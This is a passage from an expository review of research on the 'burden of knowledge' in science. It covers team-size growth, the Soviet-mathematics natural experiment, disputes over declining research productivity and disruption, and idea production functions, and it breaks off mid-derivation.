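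Two other studies give averages by field. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) covers 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024, and *The evolution of interdisciplinarity and internationalization in scientific journals* (Zhou and Amaral, 2025) covers leading journals up to 2020.

| Field | Authors per paper (Cunningham and colleagues) | Authors per paper (Zhou and Amaral) |
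|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Biology | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Chemistry | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Physics | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Economics | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.5 | – |
| Political science | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Philosophy | 1.5 | – |

The figures for physics differ so much because of papers with thousands of authors. Team size has a standard deviation of 75 authors in Zhou and Amaral's data, compared with less than three in the other study. If 999 papers have four authors each and one has 3,000, the average is about seven, even though only one paper has more than four.

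Growth has also varied between fields. Zheng and Hou (2025), in *Synergy, not size*, found that between 1960 and 2020 the average team grew from 1.66 to 7.95 authors in physics and from 2.03 to 5.46 in chemistry, but by only 13 percent in philosophy and 15 percent in history. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that in North America, computer science teams were growing almost nine times as fast as mathematics teams before 2023, and that neither trend has changed significantly since.

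A large literature may produce large teams only where people can divide up the work, which is harder with a philosophical argument than with a chemical experiment. Philosophers have more than two thousand years of earlier work to read, but they still usually work alone.

### Equipment, communication and shared credit

Particle detectors cost too much for any one institute, and often for any one country, so physicists have to share them. Biologists have long collaborated because plants and animals are scattered around the world. Vermeulen and colleagues note that botanists knew about 6,000 plant species in 1600 and had found another 12,000 by 1700, more than one person could have found alone. In both fields, these researchers work together because they need more money or more people, even if they all know the same things.

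Teams also grew in subjects that use little equipment, such as sociology, economics and mathematics, so equipment can't explain all of the growth. Between the late 1950s and the late 1990s, the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 percent.

Cheaper communication is a more general explanation. Vermeulen and colleagues cite a study of 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities, in which the average distance between collaborators at different US universities grew by 3.5 percent a year in the 1980s and 4.5 percent a year in the 1990s. Teams also grew slightly faster in the 1990s. Teams in science had been growing steadily since 1955, long before most researchers had email, but telephone calls and flights were getting cheaper during those years too, so the timing doesn't rule out this explanation. Cheaper communication and the burden of knowledge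 can also work together, since the burden of knowledge gives researchers a reason to collaborate and cheaper communication makes it easier to do so.

Teams might also have grown because the number of researchers grew, making suitable partners easier to find. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi tested this and found that in science and engineering, a subfield that doubled in size had teams only about 2 percent larger. The growth of subfields could therefore account for about 9 percent of the growth of teams.

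The number of authors per paper can also grow without any more collaboration. Suppose four mathematicians each write one paper a year, and their universities count a joint paper as a full paper for every author. If they put all four names on every paper, each gets credit for four papers a year for the same work. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that such "gift" authorship is common, partly because average output per author fell even though the total number of papers kept rising. They measured output by giving each of a paper's *n* authors credit for 1/*n* of it.

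This decline is weaker evidence of gift authorship than it seems. The authorship shares on each paper add up to one, so average output is the number of papers published in a year divided by the number of people who published. If the four mathematicians put their names on one another's papers, that average would not change. It would fall if technicians once thanked in the acknowledgments became authors, but it would also fall if honest collaboration took up more of everyone's time.

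Institutions affect team size. *The dominance of big teams in China's scientific output* (2021), a study of more than 26 million publications, found that large teams produce a greater share of research in China than elsewhere, especially in the natural sciences, and that small teams' share has fallen faster there. Chinese chemists have the same literature to master as chemists in other countries, so the burden of knowledge can hardly explain the difference.

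The growing citation advantage of team papers fits the pooling of knowledge better than it fits gift authorship, since adding the name of someone who did nothing should not make a paper more useful. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations made little difference. But a larger team also has more friends and can mention its paper at more conferences, so the trend is only suggestive.

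### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would ideally give one group of scientists much more to learn, leave a similar group alone, and compare how their teams grew. The end of the Soviet Union came close to this experiment. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted their travel, foreign publications and access to foreign journals, and few Western mathematicians read Russian. Around 1990 the restrictions ended, and decades of unfamiliar results became available at once. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague explained that researchers there had already studied similar ones in depth. Diaconis told *The New York Times* that this opened up "a whole new world".

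Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, used this event to test Jones's hypothesis. Their 2013 working paper, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, describes the method in detail. They ranked 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers between 1984 and 1989. The top three were integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations, and the bottom three were geometry, commutative algebra and the study of manifolds. The main comparison covered 133,497 papers published in these six subfields between 1970 and 2010. The researchers excluded every paper with a Soviet author, so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not enlarge the teams.

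| Subfields | Authors per paper, 1970–1990 | Authors per paper, after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Soviet work | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Weak Soviet work | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, as one would expect if email and changing customs affected all mathematicians. The relevant measure is the extra growth in the subfields with strong Soviet work, which was about 8 percent (1.33 / 1.23 ≈ 1.08). A regression that allowed for lasting differences between subfields and for changes common to all of them produced the same estimate.

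The choice of mathematics as the field to study also largely rules out equipment costs as the reason teams grew. In biology, a subfield that suddenly gained many new results might also have needed new machines to follow them up, and teams might have grown to share the cost.

The researchers also tested the rest of the hypothesis. Mathematicians in the subfields with strong Soviet work began to cite more Soviet papers, and the increase came mainly from larger teams. These mathematicians also specialized more. The number of topics they published on over five-year periods fell by about 7 percent relative to that of mathematicians in the other subfields. Among mathematicians five years into their careers, it fell by 6 percent. Gift authorship would not explain this drop.

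The gap in team size between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then began to widen. It took about eight years to become statistically significant and was still growing in 2010. This slow response is plausible if established mathematicians keep working as they always have while each new group of students adapts to the larger body of knowledge. But other causes could also have contributed over so long a period. For example, cheap computers may have encouraged collaboration more in partial differential equations than in commutative algebra, which has fewer uses in engineering and computing.

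### Competition for jobs

The main rival explanation is that Soviet mathematicians came to the West along with their papers. Borjas and Doran, the economists who first ranked the subfields in this way, studied the large influx of Soviet mathematicians after 1992. American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet work became less productive, were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and produced fewer outstanding papers. Mathematicians in that position might look for coauthors to spread the risk of failure, even if they had nothing new to learn.

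To separate the two explanations, Agrawal and colleagues studied Japan, which received the Soviet papers but had no documented influx of Soviet mathematicians. In Japanese journals, teams in the subfields with strong Soviet work grew by about 7 percent more than teams in other subfields. Foreigners also publish in Japanese journals, but the extra growth was, if anything, larger in the less prominent journals, which probably attract fewer foreign authors. Competition for jobs may have contributed elsewhere but is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

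The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The main estimate compares only six subfields, three in each group, and with so few, the usual statistical methods tend to overstate precision. When the researchers compared the top three, five or ten subfields with all the rest, the extra growth was only 4 or 5 percent. When they used every subfield's exact rank, the extra growth was no longer statistically significant.

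Agrawal and colleagues roughly estimate that the new knowledge caused 24 percent of the growth of these teams, dividing the 8 percent of extra growth by the 33 percent total. The estimate could be too low, because Western mathematics was also accumulating in all six subfields and may have enlarged teams in all of them. It could also be too high for normal times, because researchers may absorb new knowledge more easily when it arrives gradually. In experimental physics, where equipment matters more, knowledge may account for a smaller share. Still, this is the best evidence that more knowledge causes larger teams, since most other studies show only that both have grown.

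### What coordination costs

Zheng and Hou tried to estimate the benefits and costs of teamwork from the team sizes that researchers choose. In their model, the total payoff to a team of *g* people is

R(g) = α × g^β × e^(−γ(g − 1))

where β measures how strongly the benefits grow with the size of the team, γ measures how fast the costs of coordination grow, and α sets the scale. If β is greater than γ, the payoff peaks at a team size of β/γ. In materials science they estimate β at 3.69 and γ at 0.70, so the best team has about five people. In philosophy β is about zero and γ is 0.77, so each additional author cuts the total payoff by more than half. In physics γ is only 0.03, and another author costs about 3 percent.

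Zheng and Hou assume that common team sizes are common because researchers gain a lot from them. If gift authorship became more common, their estimate of γ, which represents the difficulty of coordination, would therefore fall. They find that γ declined between 1960 and 2020 and suggest better communication as a reason, but their method can't show whether working together became easier.

Synthesis centers show more directly what it takes to combine specialists' knowledge. These research centers, mostly in ecology and related subjects, bring together people from different disciplines to work on a shared problem using existing data. *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* (Hackett, Leahey and colleagues, 2021) describes groups of 6 to 20 people who meet several times over two or three years, for several days each time. If 12 people meet four times for four days, they spend a combined 192 working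 days in meetings, which is most of a year's work for one person, not counting travel or work between meetings.

The meetings seem to achieve their purpose. Hackett and colleagues compared 1,526 papers from two such centers with more than 385,000 papers from leading journals and found that the centers' papers covered a wider range of topics. But papers with more diverse topics received fewer citations, so the people who combined fields may have earned less credit for it. The centers select people who want to collaborate and pay for them to meet, and most teams have neither advantage.

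Very large projects have a different problem. Critics worried that they would leave scientists with less freedom and room for creativity. James Watson and Francis Crick worked relatively independently when they worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. The Human Genome Project, which began decades later, involved hundreds of scientists in laboratories around the world. Vermeulen and colleagues quote a description of sequencing as "massive, goal-driven and mind-numbingly dull".

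### What large and small teams produce

In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, and found that large teams produced different kinds of work from individuals. This suggests that a team of specialists can't fully replace one person with broad knowledge. They used the disruption index, which is positive if later authors tend to cite a work without the sources it built on. Scholars dispute whether the index measures originality.

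In all three kinds of work, disruption fell with each additional team member. Of single-author papers, 8.6 percent ranked in the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. Yet ten-author papers were 50 percent more likely than the average paper to rank in the top 5 percent by citations. Large teams tended to build on recent, popular research and gained attention quickly, while individuals and small teams drew more often on older, less popular ideas and waited longer for recognition.

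The pattern held in about 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The study's data on papers left out conference publications.

Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person and found that people's work was less disruptive when they worked in larger teams, which suggests that the pattern isn't simply due to large teams attracting a different kind of scientist. Differences in topic explained only a small part of the effect. But people also choose teams to suit their projects. A biologist with an odd idea may pursue it alone because nobody will fund it, then join 30 colleagues to extend an established method. Her two papers would differ even if team size had no influence on her ideas.

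Large teams may still avoid risky ideas because of their size. Thirty people need a steady supply of grants, and it is easier to get a grant for extending something that works. All 30 also have to agree on a plan, so an idea that only one of them understands may be dropped early. If so, the burden of knowledge indirectly makes research more cautious, because it leads people to work in teams that choose safer projects than their members would have chosen alone.

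### Leaders and supporting members

Team members do not contribute equally to a team's ideas. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors reported who did what, and sorted the tasks into leadership, such as conceiving, designing and writing up a study, and support, such as collecting data. They then calculated the share of each paper's authors who played a leading role. A team in which two of eight authors led the work has a share of 0.25 and is quite hierarchical, while one in which all eight led has a share of 1 and is flat.

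Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the share for 16.4 million papers published between 1950 and 2015. Its estimates correlated at 0.66 with the shares that authors reported. Flat teams were more likely to combine ideas in new ways, while hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas. Papers from hierarchical teams received more citations in the first ten years but fewer after 20 years. Leaders of hierarchical teams published more than leaders of flat ones, while supporting members published less. These differences remained when the researchers compared teams of the same size and the same person in different teams, though they say it is unclear what causes what.

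Hierarchical teams, in which fewer than half the authors led, rose from 50 percent of all teams in 1950 to 70 percent in 2015. Some of this increase comes from team size alone, because a two-person team with at least one leader can't be hierarchical by this definition. Replacing pairs with larger groups therefore makes more teams count as hierarchical even if nobody behaves differently.

These findings complicate the idea that teams grow because each member supplies missing knowledge. If most of the additional people collect data under someone else's direction, they may be supplying labor instead. But supporting roles can also require rare skills. Xu and colleagues count data analysis as support, yet a statistician who analyzes a clinical trial may know things that nobody else on the team does. Their categories identify who directed the research but provide little information about what each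 member had to learn.

Hierarchy does reduce the cost of coordination, but the breadth that a leader needs becomes harder to acquire as each specialty gets deeper.

### Whether teamwork removes the burden

Teamwork divides up the learning without reducing the total amount there is to learn. Suppose that a project draws on two topics and that two people each have 50 years between the start of training and retirement. They can both learn both topics and work separately, or they can learn one each and work together. Suppose that if they work together, coordination takes up 12 percent of their time. The table gives the total years of useful work the two can do in each case.

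| Years to learn each topic | Working separately | Working together |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 81 |
| 6 | 76 | 77 |
| 10 | 60 | 70 |

The two researchers do better working separately when each topic takes four years to learn. Teamwork is slightly better at six years and much better at ten. If the time rose from four years to ten, they would lose 24 years of useful work between them by continuing to work alone. Switching to teamwork would reduce the loss to about 14 years, with about ten spent on coordination and four on extra training.

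In this example, teamwork removes roughly 40 percent of the burden and turns another 40 percent into coordination work. These proportions depend on the 12 percent figure, which is arbitrary, and nobody has measured the true figure well across science. But some added coordination is hard to avoid, because as topics get deeper, teamwork becomes worthwhile even for people who find it difficult. More researchers then have to coordinate where their predecessors could work alone.

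Better communication would help. The two specialists with ten-year topics would have 76 years of useful work instead of 70 if coordination took 5 percent of their time instead of 12. But even if coordination took no time, they would have only 80 years. That is four fewer than two people working alone had when each topic took four years to learn, because each specialist still has to spend ten years learning one topic.

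## Whether progress has slowed, and what else could explain it

If researchers spend more of their lives learning and coordinating, each should achieve less, unless better tools make up the difference. Several studies have found such a decline. But economists disagree about whether it means ideas have become harder to find, and the burden of knowledge is one of several possible causes.

### Growth per researcher

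The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (This Jones is Charles, not Benjamin.) They define

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate is how fast the thing researchers are trying to improve, such as the yield of a cornfield, increases. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research and development (R&D) spending by a typical researcher's pay. A company that spends $10 million when researchers earn $100,000 counts as having 100 researchers, even if it employs 60 and spends the rest on equipment.

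Their clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace for decades, but by 2014 they needed 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971. Growth per researcher had therefore fallen by 94 percent, or about 7 percent a year.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay that disputes their conclusion, summarizes two of their other cases. Yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, while research aimed at raising them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. Across the US economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Even if productivity growth had held steady, that increase in research over 80 years would mean that growth per researcher fell by nearly 4 percent a year.

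For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved from a disease with the number of clinical trials or articles about it. Years saved per trial or article fell in the long run. But in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this and related evidence, Clancy points out that this ratio held steady or rose in some periods, mostly before 1990. Cotton and wheat yields also kept growing through long periods when research effort barely changed.

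The decline also appears outside the United States. Clancy describes a study that found a similar fall in sales growth per researcher among German firms and a steeper one among Chinese firms. Another study found that research productivity fell in manufacturing in all five countries it covered, but its results for information services were mixed.

### What the definition takes for granted

This definition assumes that a fixed number of researchers should produce steady percentage growth. Clancy illustrates the problem with a food scientist who invents one recipe a year. If ten recipes exist, the new one adds 10 percent to the total, but if 100 exist, it adds only 1 percent. By this definition, research productivity has fallen by 90 percent, even though inventing a recipe takes no more work or learning than before.

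Clancy answers that researchers get better equipment as the economy grows. With a better kitchen and a larger library, the food scientist might invent two recipes a year, then four, and so keep the percentage steady. In standard growth models, under assumptions Clancy finds reasonable, such improvements are just large enough for a fixed number of effective researchers to keep growth steady. If growth per researcher falls anyway, ideas may have become harder to find, or better tools may have helped research less than the models assume.

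*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, questions whether more research effort speeds up growth in the way Bloom and colleagues assume. Their equation can be written as

growth rate = constant × (research effort)^λ × (existing technology)^(−β)

where β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, so steady growth despite a 20-fold increase in effort means that progress has become much harder. If λ is close to zero, perhaps because additional researchers mostly duplicate one another's work, the extra effort would have done little anyway, and steady growth reveals nothing about β.

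According to the survey, nothing in Bloom and colleagues' paper or data shows that λ is well above zero. Anyone who doubts that λ is that high has little reason to trust the paper's estimate for the whole economy, which implies that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32 percent. It would be surprising if research had almost no effect on growth, but evidence that the effect is large must come from other sources.

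Researchers may also have goals that the growth rate doesn't measure. Breeding corn to resist drought, for example, adds nothing to the harvest in a wet year. Clancy accepts this point but doubts that it can explain much of the decline. Corn research could be as productive as ever only if the share of it aimed at raising yields had fallen by 83 to 95 percent.

The medical case is weaker because it depends on counts of trials and articles. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) presents a corrected census of trials and concludes that drug research only appears to have become less productive because of how earlier studies measured research. Other kinds of medical research have roughly doubled since 2010, while the average quality of publications has declined by various measures. If many of the additional articles contain little research, the years of life saved per article will fall even if discoveries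 are no harder to make.

### Ideas that do not lead to growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything that stops good ideas from raising output will look like a shortage of ideas. In an example from Asterisk, plant breeders develop better seeds but farmers don't buy them, so yields stagnate.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and growth separately. They linked census records of US firms for 1977–2021 to the firms' patents, which they used as a measure of ideas. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017, as did breakthrough patents per dollar. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

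Results depend on which firms a study covers. Patents per dollar fell among publicly traded companies, which Bloom and colleagues used for their study of firms, but those companies' share of patents also fell, from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 percent as information and service firms came to produce most of them, so a study limited to manufacturing would miss most recent breakthroughs.

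Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time to estimate how its patents change with its R&D spending. In the late 1970s, when a firm raised its spending by 10 percent, it got about 2.5 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it got about 4.7 percent more. These estimates do not prove that the spending caused the patents.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since the patent office may have lowered its standards and many ideas never become patents. Fort and colleagues argue that if patents had become less valuable, the link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker should have weakened. It held steady and was strongest in the later years. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because firms growing for other reasons may also file more patents.

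The growth that firms achieved apart from their own patents declined, especially after 2002. Asterisk attributes the decline to markets, citing evidence that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones and that firms behind the leaders have become less likely to catch up. Fort and colleagues mention another possibility, that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. The burden of knowledge could contribute to this, because engineers may find it harder to understand and use other firms' inventions as they become more specialized.

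If the burden were the main influence on industrial research, however, patents per dollar should have fallen, because firms must pay for innovators' longer training and for the time teams spend coordinating. Other improvements, such as better computers, seem to have outweighed these costs, at least for inventions that firms patent. This is consistent with Jones's evidence that inventors narrowed their fields and worked in larger teams, but it suggests that they coped fairly well.

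### The dispute over disruption

A separate debate concerns the kind of work researchers do. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated the disruption index for 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after each work appeared. The index is high when later authors cite a work without also citing its sources.

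| Type of work | Period | Average at start | Average at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the social sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Papers in the physical sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Patents in computers and communications | 1980–2010 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Patents in drugs and medicine | 1980–2010 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

An important paper can have a low score. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA and a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham both contributed to Nobel Prizes. The first scores 0.62, while the second scores −0.22 because it applied theorems that later authors kept citing.

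The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed almost constant while the total grew rapidly. If 100 of 1,000 papers are highly disruptive in one decade and 100 of 10,000 in a later one, their share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent even though their number hasn't changed. But science employed far more people by the end of the period, so the number of researchers per breakthrough still rose.

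Park and colleagues found a similar trend in language. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" became less common in the titles of papers, while "improve" and "enhance" became more common. The number of different words in titles also fell as a share of all words. That is weaker evidence, because common words recur, so the share falls automatically as more titles are added.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) traced the decline to records that list no references. Nj and Nk count the later papers that cite a paper's references, so both are zero when no references are recorded. The formula then reduces to Ni/Ni, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if even one later paper cites it.

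A few such records can greatly change the average. Suppose that 10 percent of an early year's papers have no recorded references and that the rest score 0.02 on average. The overall average is then about 0.12. If the share without references later falls to 2 percent, the average drops to about 0.04, even though the other papers are as disruptive as before.

Holst and colleagues found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from one of the 2023 study's charts, though the study's calculations included them. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. For patents, it became much smaller. They also checked the original documents of 100 papers with no recorded references in SciSciNet, a similar database, and found that 93 had references. Better record-keeping could therefore make science seem less disruptive over time.

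In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the poor records were in the critics' own database. About 20 percent of the works they could identify in it were not research, including obituaries, *Sushi For Dummies* and books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the database behind the 2023 study. That database had the references for 45 of them, and the other three were marked in ways that excluded them from the study.

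This reply shows that the check of 100 papers is weak evidence about the original data, but it does not explain why the original decline nearly vanished without the papers that scored 1. Park and colleagues say they deliberately included papers without references because some pioneering works had nothing to cite. However, a trend that depends heavily on such papers describes a small part of science, which readers cannot see from the average.

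Park and colleagues also applied their critics' statistical model to the original data, with a separate adjustment for works without references. Disruption still fell significantly, by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. They point out that 0.082 is about the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. However, the fall for papers is only about a fifth of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the table. For patents, about half of the original decline remains. The decline probably happened, but among papers it was much smaller than in the famous figures.

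Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number of references and citations for each work, and the average score declined almost as it did in the real data. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling largely preserves Nk, the number of later papers that cite a work's sources but not the work itself. A higher Nk moves the score closer to zero. When they left Nk out of the formula, disruption declined in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data.

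### What 105 studies add

In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 105 studies and report that the large majority found a decline. Three of the five researchers wrote the 2023 paper. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because many apply similar indexes to the same few databases and could share the same errors.

Studies that measure disruption without citations are more informative. One analyzed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found that disruption declined in car models, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints, although it stayed stable within individual schools of printmaking. The burden of knowledge doesn't easily explain the declines in the arts, where it should matter little. The artistic examples suggest that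 new styles and technologies may simply begin with bold departures and then mature.

The catalog also includes exceptions, with disruption rising in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in artificial intelligence research. One study of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 found that, after controls, any trend in disruption was "at the level of noise". Wu, Wu and colleagues object that the steepest decline came before 1995 and that the study left out papers with fewer than ten references, which may have removed disruptive work. Their first objection is fair, but it also means the evidence for a continuing decline is weaker than for a past one.

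### Whether the easy discoveries have gone

Even if progress per researcher has slowed, the cause may be that easy discoveries are running out, rather than the burden of knowledge. Park and colleagues doubt this because disruption fell at similar rates in many fields, and it seems unlikely that all of them would run out of easy discoveries at the same pace. But fields also accumulate knowledge at different rates, so the same argument counts against the burden of knowledge. Something common to all fields, such as changes in how authors cite or how databases record references, would more easily explain a similar decline across them.

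Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested depletion more directly. They found that US firms produced more new knowledge as existing knowledge grew, whereas firms should produce less if ideas were running out. The highest research productivity achieved by any firm also rose over time, although a general decline remained after they accounted for knowledge and research labor. These results count against depletion as the main cause, but they count almost as much against the burden of knowledge, which should also grow with existing knowledge.

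Young fields have both plenty of easy discoveries and little to learn, so studying them can't show whether progress slows because easy discoveries run out or because the burden of knowledge grows. A new instrument in an old field is a better test. For example, a new telescope that reveals thousands of previously unseen objects makes more easy discoveries available, but students still need years of physics to interpret them. If output per astronomer recovers while training stays just as long and specialties just as narrow, the main constraint was a shortage of easy discoveries, whereas the burden of knowledge was the main constraint if output barely changes because few people know enough to use the data.

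### Crowded fields

Johan Chu and James Evans argue in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) that progress could also slow because too many papers appear at once. When a field publishes very many papers each year, reviewers and readers have little time for any one of them. They rely on well-known work to orient themselves, and new ideas compete for so little attention that few can gain a following.

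Citation data showed the pattern Chu and Evans expected. In larger fields, a greater share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers in these fields were less likely ever to become highly cited or to disrupt existing work, and those that did become prominent rarely gained attention gradually.

Citations measure attention, so specialists may use a good idea long before the paper behind it becomes one of the most cited. Crowding is easy to confuse with the burden of knowledge because both involve too much to read, but crowding depends on how many papers appear each year, while the burden depends on how much a newcomer has to understand.

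An old field with few active researchers can have a heavy burden of knowledge without being crowded, and the reverse can be true of a fashionable new field. If old, quiet fields have long training and narrow specialties but new papers still displace established ones, then the burden explains the training and specialization, and crowding explains why new papers in busier fields rarely displace established ones. A sharp fall in the number of new papers would also help separate the two explanations, because crowding would ease within a few years while students would still have just as much to learn.

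### Funding and incentives

Hiscott (2023), in *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study*, reports two explanations for declining disruption: the work needed to reach the frontier and the "publish or perish" culture of science. If universities reward a steady flow of papers, a biologist who needs a job in two years would be unwise to spend five on an idea that might fail. She may choose a safe extension of her last project even if she knows enough to pursue the riskier idea.

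Changing incentives only partly fit the timing of the decline. In Park and colleagues' data, disruption fell fastest in the earlier decades, so incentives can be the main cause only if they were already changing then. Incentives also do little to explain why patents became less disruptive, since most inventors work for companies that care more about products than publications.

Comparing scientists under different funding rules would be more informative, because they face the same literature. If those with long, flexible grants did more original work than equally able colleagues with short ones, without training longer or covering more topics, incentives would explain the difference. If longer grants helped only scientists who used the extra time to learn another field, the burden would be the better explanation. For a fair comparison, funders would have to assign the grants at random, since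 they tend to give the most freedom to scientists they already consider original.

### Less able entrants

The average researcher may also achieve less because more people now work in research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, report that the share of US workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If most of the people best suited to research were already doing it, this growth must have brought in less suited people.

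Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their pay. Researchers who moved to other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who are only just willing to do research are less able than the average researcher. The spread of researchers' pay also widened after 1960, as one would expect if employers had hired people of more varied ability. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model to these facts and estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. The main reason was that many more people went to college, although researchers became a smaller share of college graduates.

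If the average ability of chip researchers had also halved, the 18-fold increase in their number would amount to only a ninefold increase in research talent. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that allowing for lower ability multiplies the predicted long-run growth rate by 1.85. In their equations, this makes the permanent drag from accumulated knowledge 46 percent weaker than it would otherwise seem.

The 49 percent figure depends on how well pay reflects ability. Employers may have begun to pay their best researchers much more for other reasons, which would widen the spread in pay without any decline in ability. But Ekerdt and Wu also cite evidence from Denmark that does not rely on pay. After a 2002 policy change there expanded PhD enrollment, the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially.

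A decline caused by less able entrants should end once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, whereas the burden of knowledge can keep growing as long as knowledge accumulates. Such a decline should also leave the best researchers unaffected, since they would have entered research anyway. But Jones found that even great innovators started later over time.

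## Whether research by humans alone limits itself

Each discovery adds to what later researchers may have to learn, so research might eventually limit itself. This could mean any of three things:

- Progress stops, because knowledge reaches a ceiling.
- Progress continues forever, but its growth rate falls toward zero.
- The growth rate holds steady, but only as long as the number of researchers keeps rising.

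Discovery would end only if there were a limit to how far it can go, and most of the evidence for slowing progress doesn't show whether there is one. The 18-fold rise in chip research, for example, shows that steady progress came to need many more people, but that could be true whether or not chips were close to the best anyone can build.

### What the growth equation predicts

An idea production function is an equation that relates new ideas to the number of researchers and the stock of existing ideas. A standard version is

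dA/dt = c × L × A^φ

where A is existing knowledge, L is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and dA/dt is the knowledge they add each year. (This is the equation Bloom and colleagues used, with λ set to 1 and φ equal to 1 − β.) The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects each researcher's output. If φ is positive, a researcher adds more each year as knowledge accumulates. If it is zero, she adds as much as her predecessors did, and if it is negative, she adds less.

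Economists usually measure A by productivity. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Charles Jones uses that measure and puts φ at about −2 for the US economy. His figures imply a φ of about 0.8 for computer chips and −5 or −6 for corn and soybeans.

When L is constant, the equation implies that A^(1−φ) rises by the same amount every year. If φ is −2, A³ rises in a straight line. To double A, researchers have to raise A³ from 1 to 8, and to double A again they have to raise A³ from 8 to 64. The second doubling therefore takes eight times as long as the first. In general, if A starts at 1 and grows at a rate g in the first year, then after t years

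A = (1 + (1 − φ) × g × t)^(1/(1 − φ))

Over long periods, A grows roughly as t^(1/(1−φ)). The table shows what happens if knowledge initially grows by 1 percent a year and the number of researchers stays constant.

| φ | Growth rate after 100 years | Years for first doubling | Years for second doubling | Years for third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.8 | 0.83% | 74 | 85 | 98 |
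| 0 | 0.5% | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| −2 | 0.25% | 233 | 1,867 | 14,933 |

For any φ below 1, the growth rate falls toward zero, but knowledge still eventually passes any given level. If φ is −2, however, the third doubling of knowledge takes longer than farming has existed.

Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) complain in *When economic growth is less than exponential* that economists tend to overlook the outcomes between exponential growth and stagnation. They found that a curve of the same form as the one above fits income per person in rich countries after the Second World War very well. They do not claim that it fits better than a postwar recovery followed by steady growth would, and the two would be hard to tell apart over a few decades.

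Their analysis also includes a case in which research does stop. If the workforce is constant and people value the future less than the present, the best plan eventually moves everyone from research into production. People could still make new discoveries, but the return on research keeps falling until it is too small to justify the wait.

### How many researchers a steady rate would take

The growth rate of knowledge is c × L × A^(φ−1). It stays constant only if L grows as fast as A^(1−φ), so if the number of researchers grows at a rate n, long-run growth settles at

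growth rate = n / (1 − φ)

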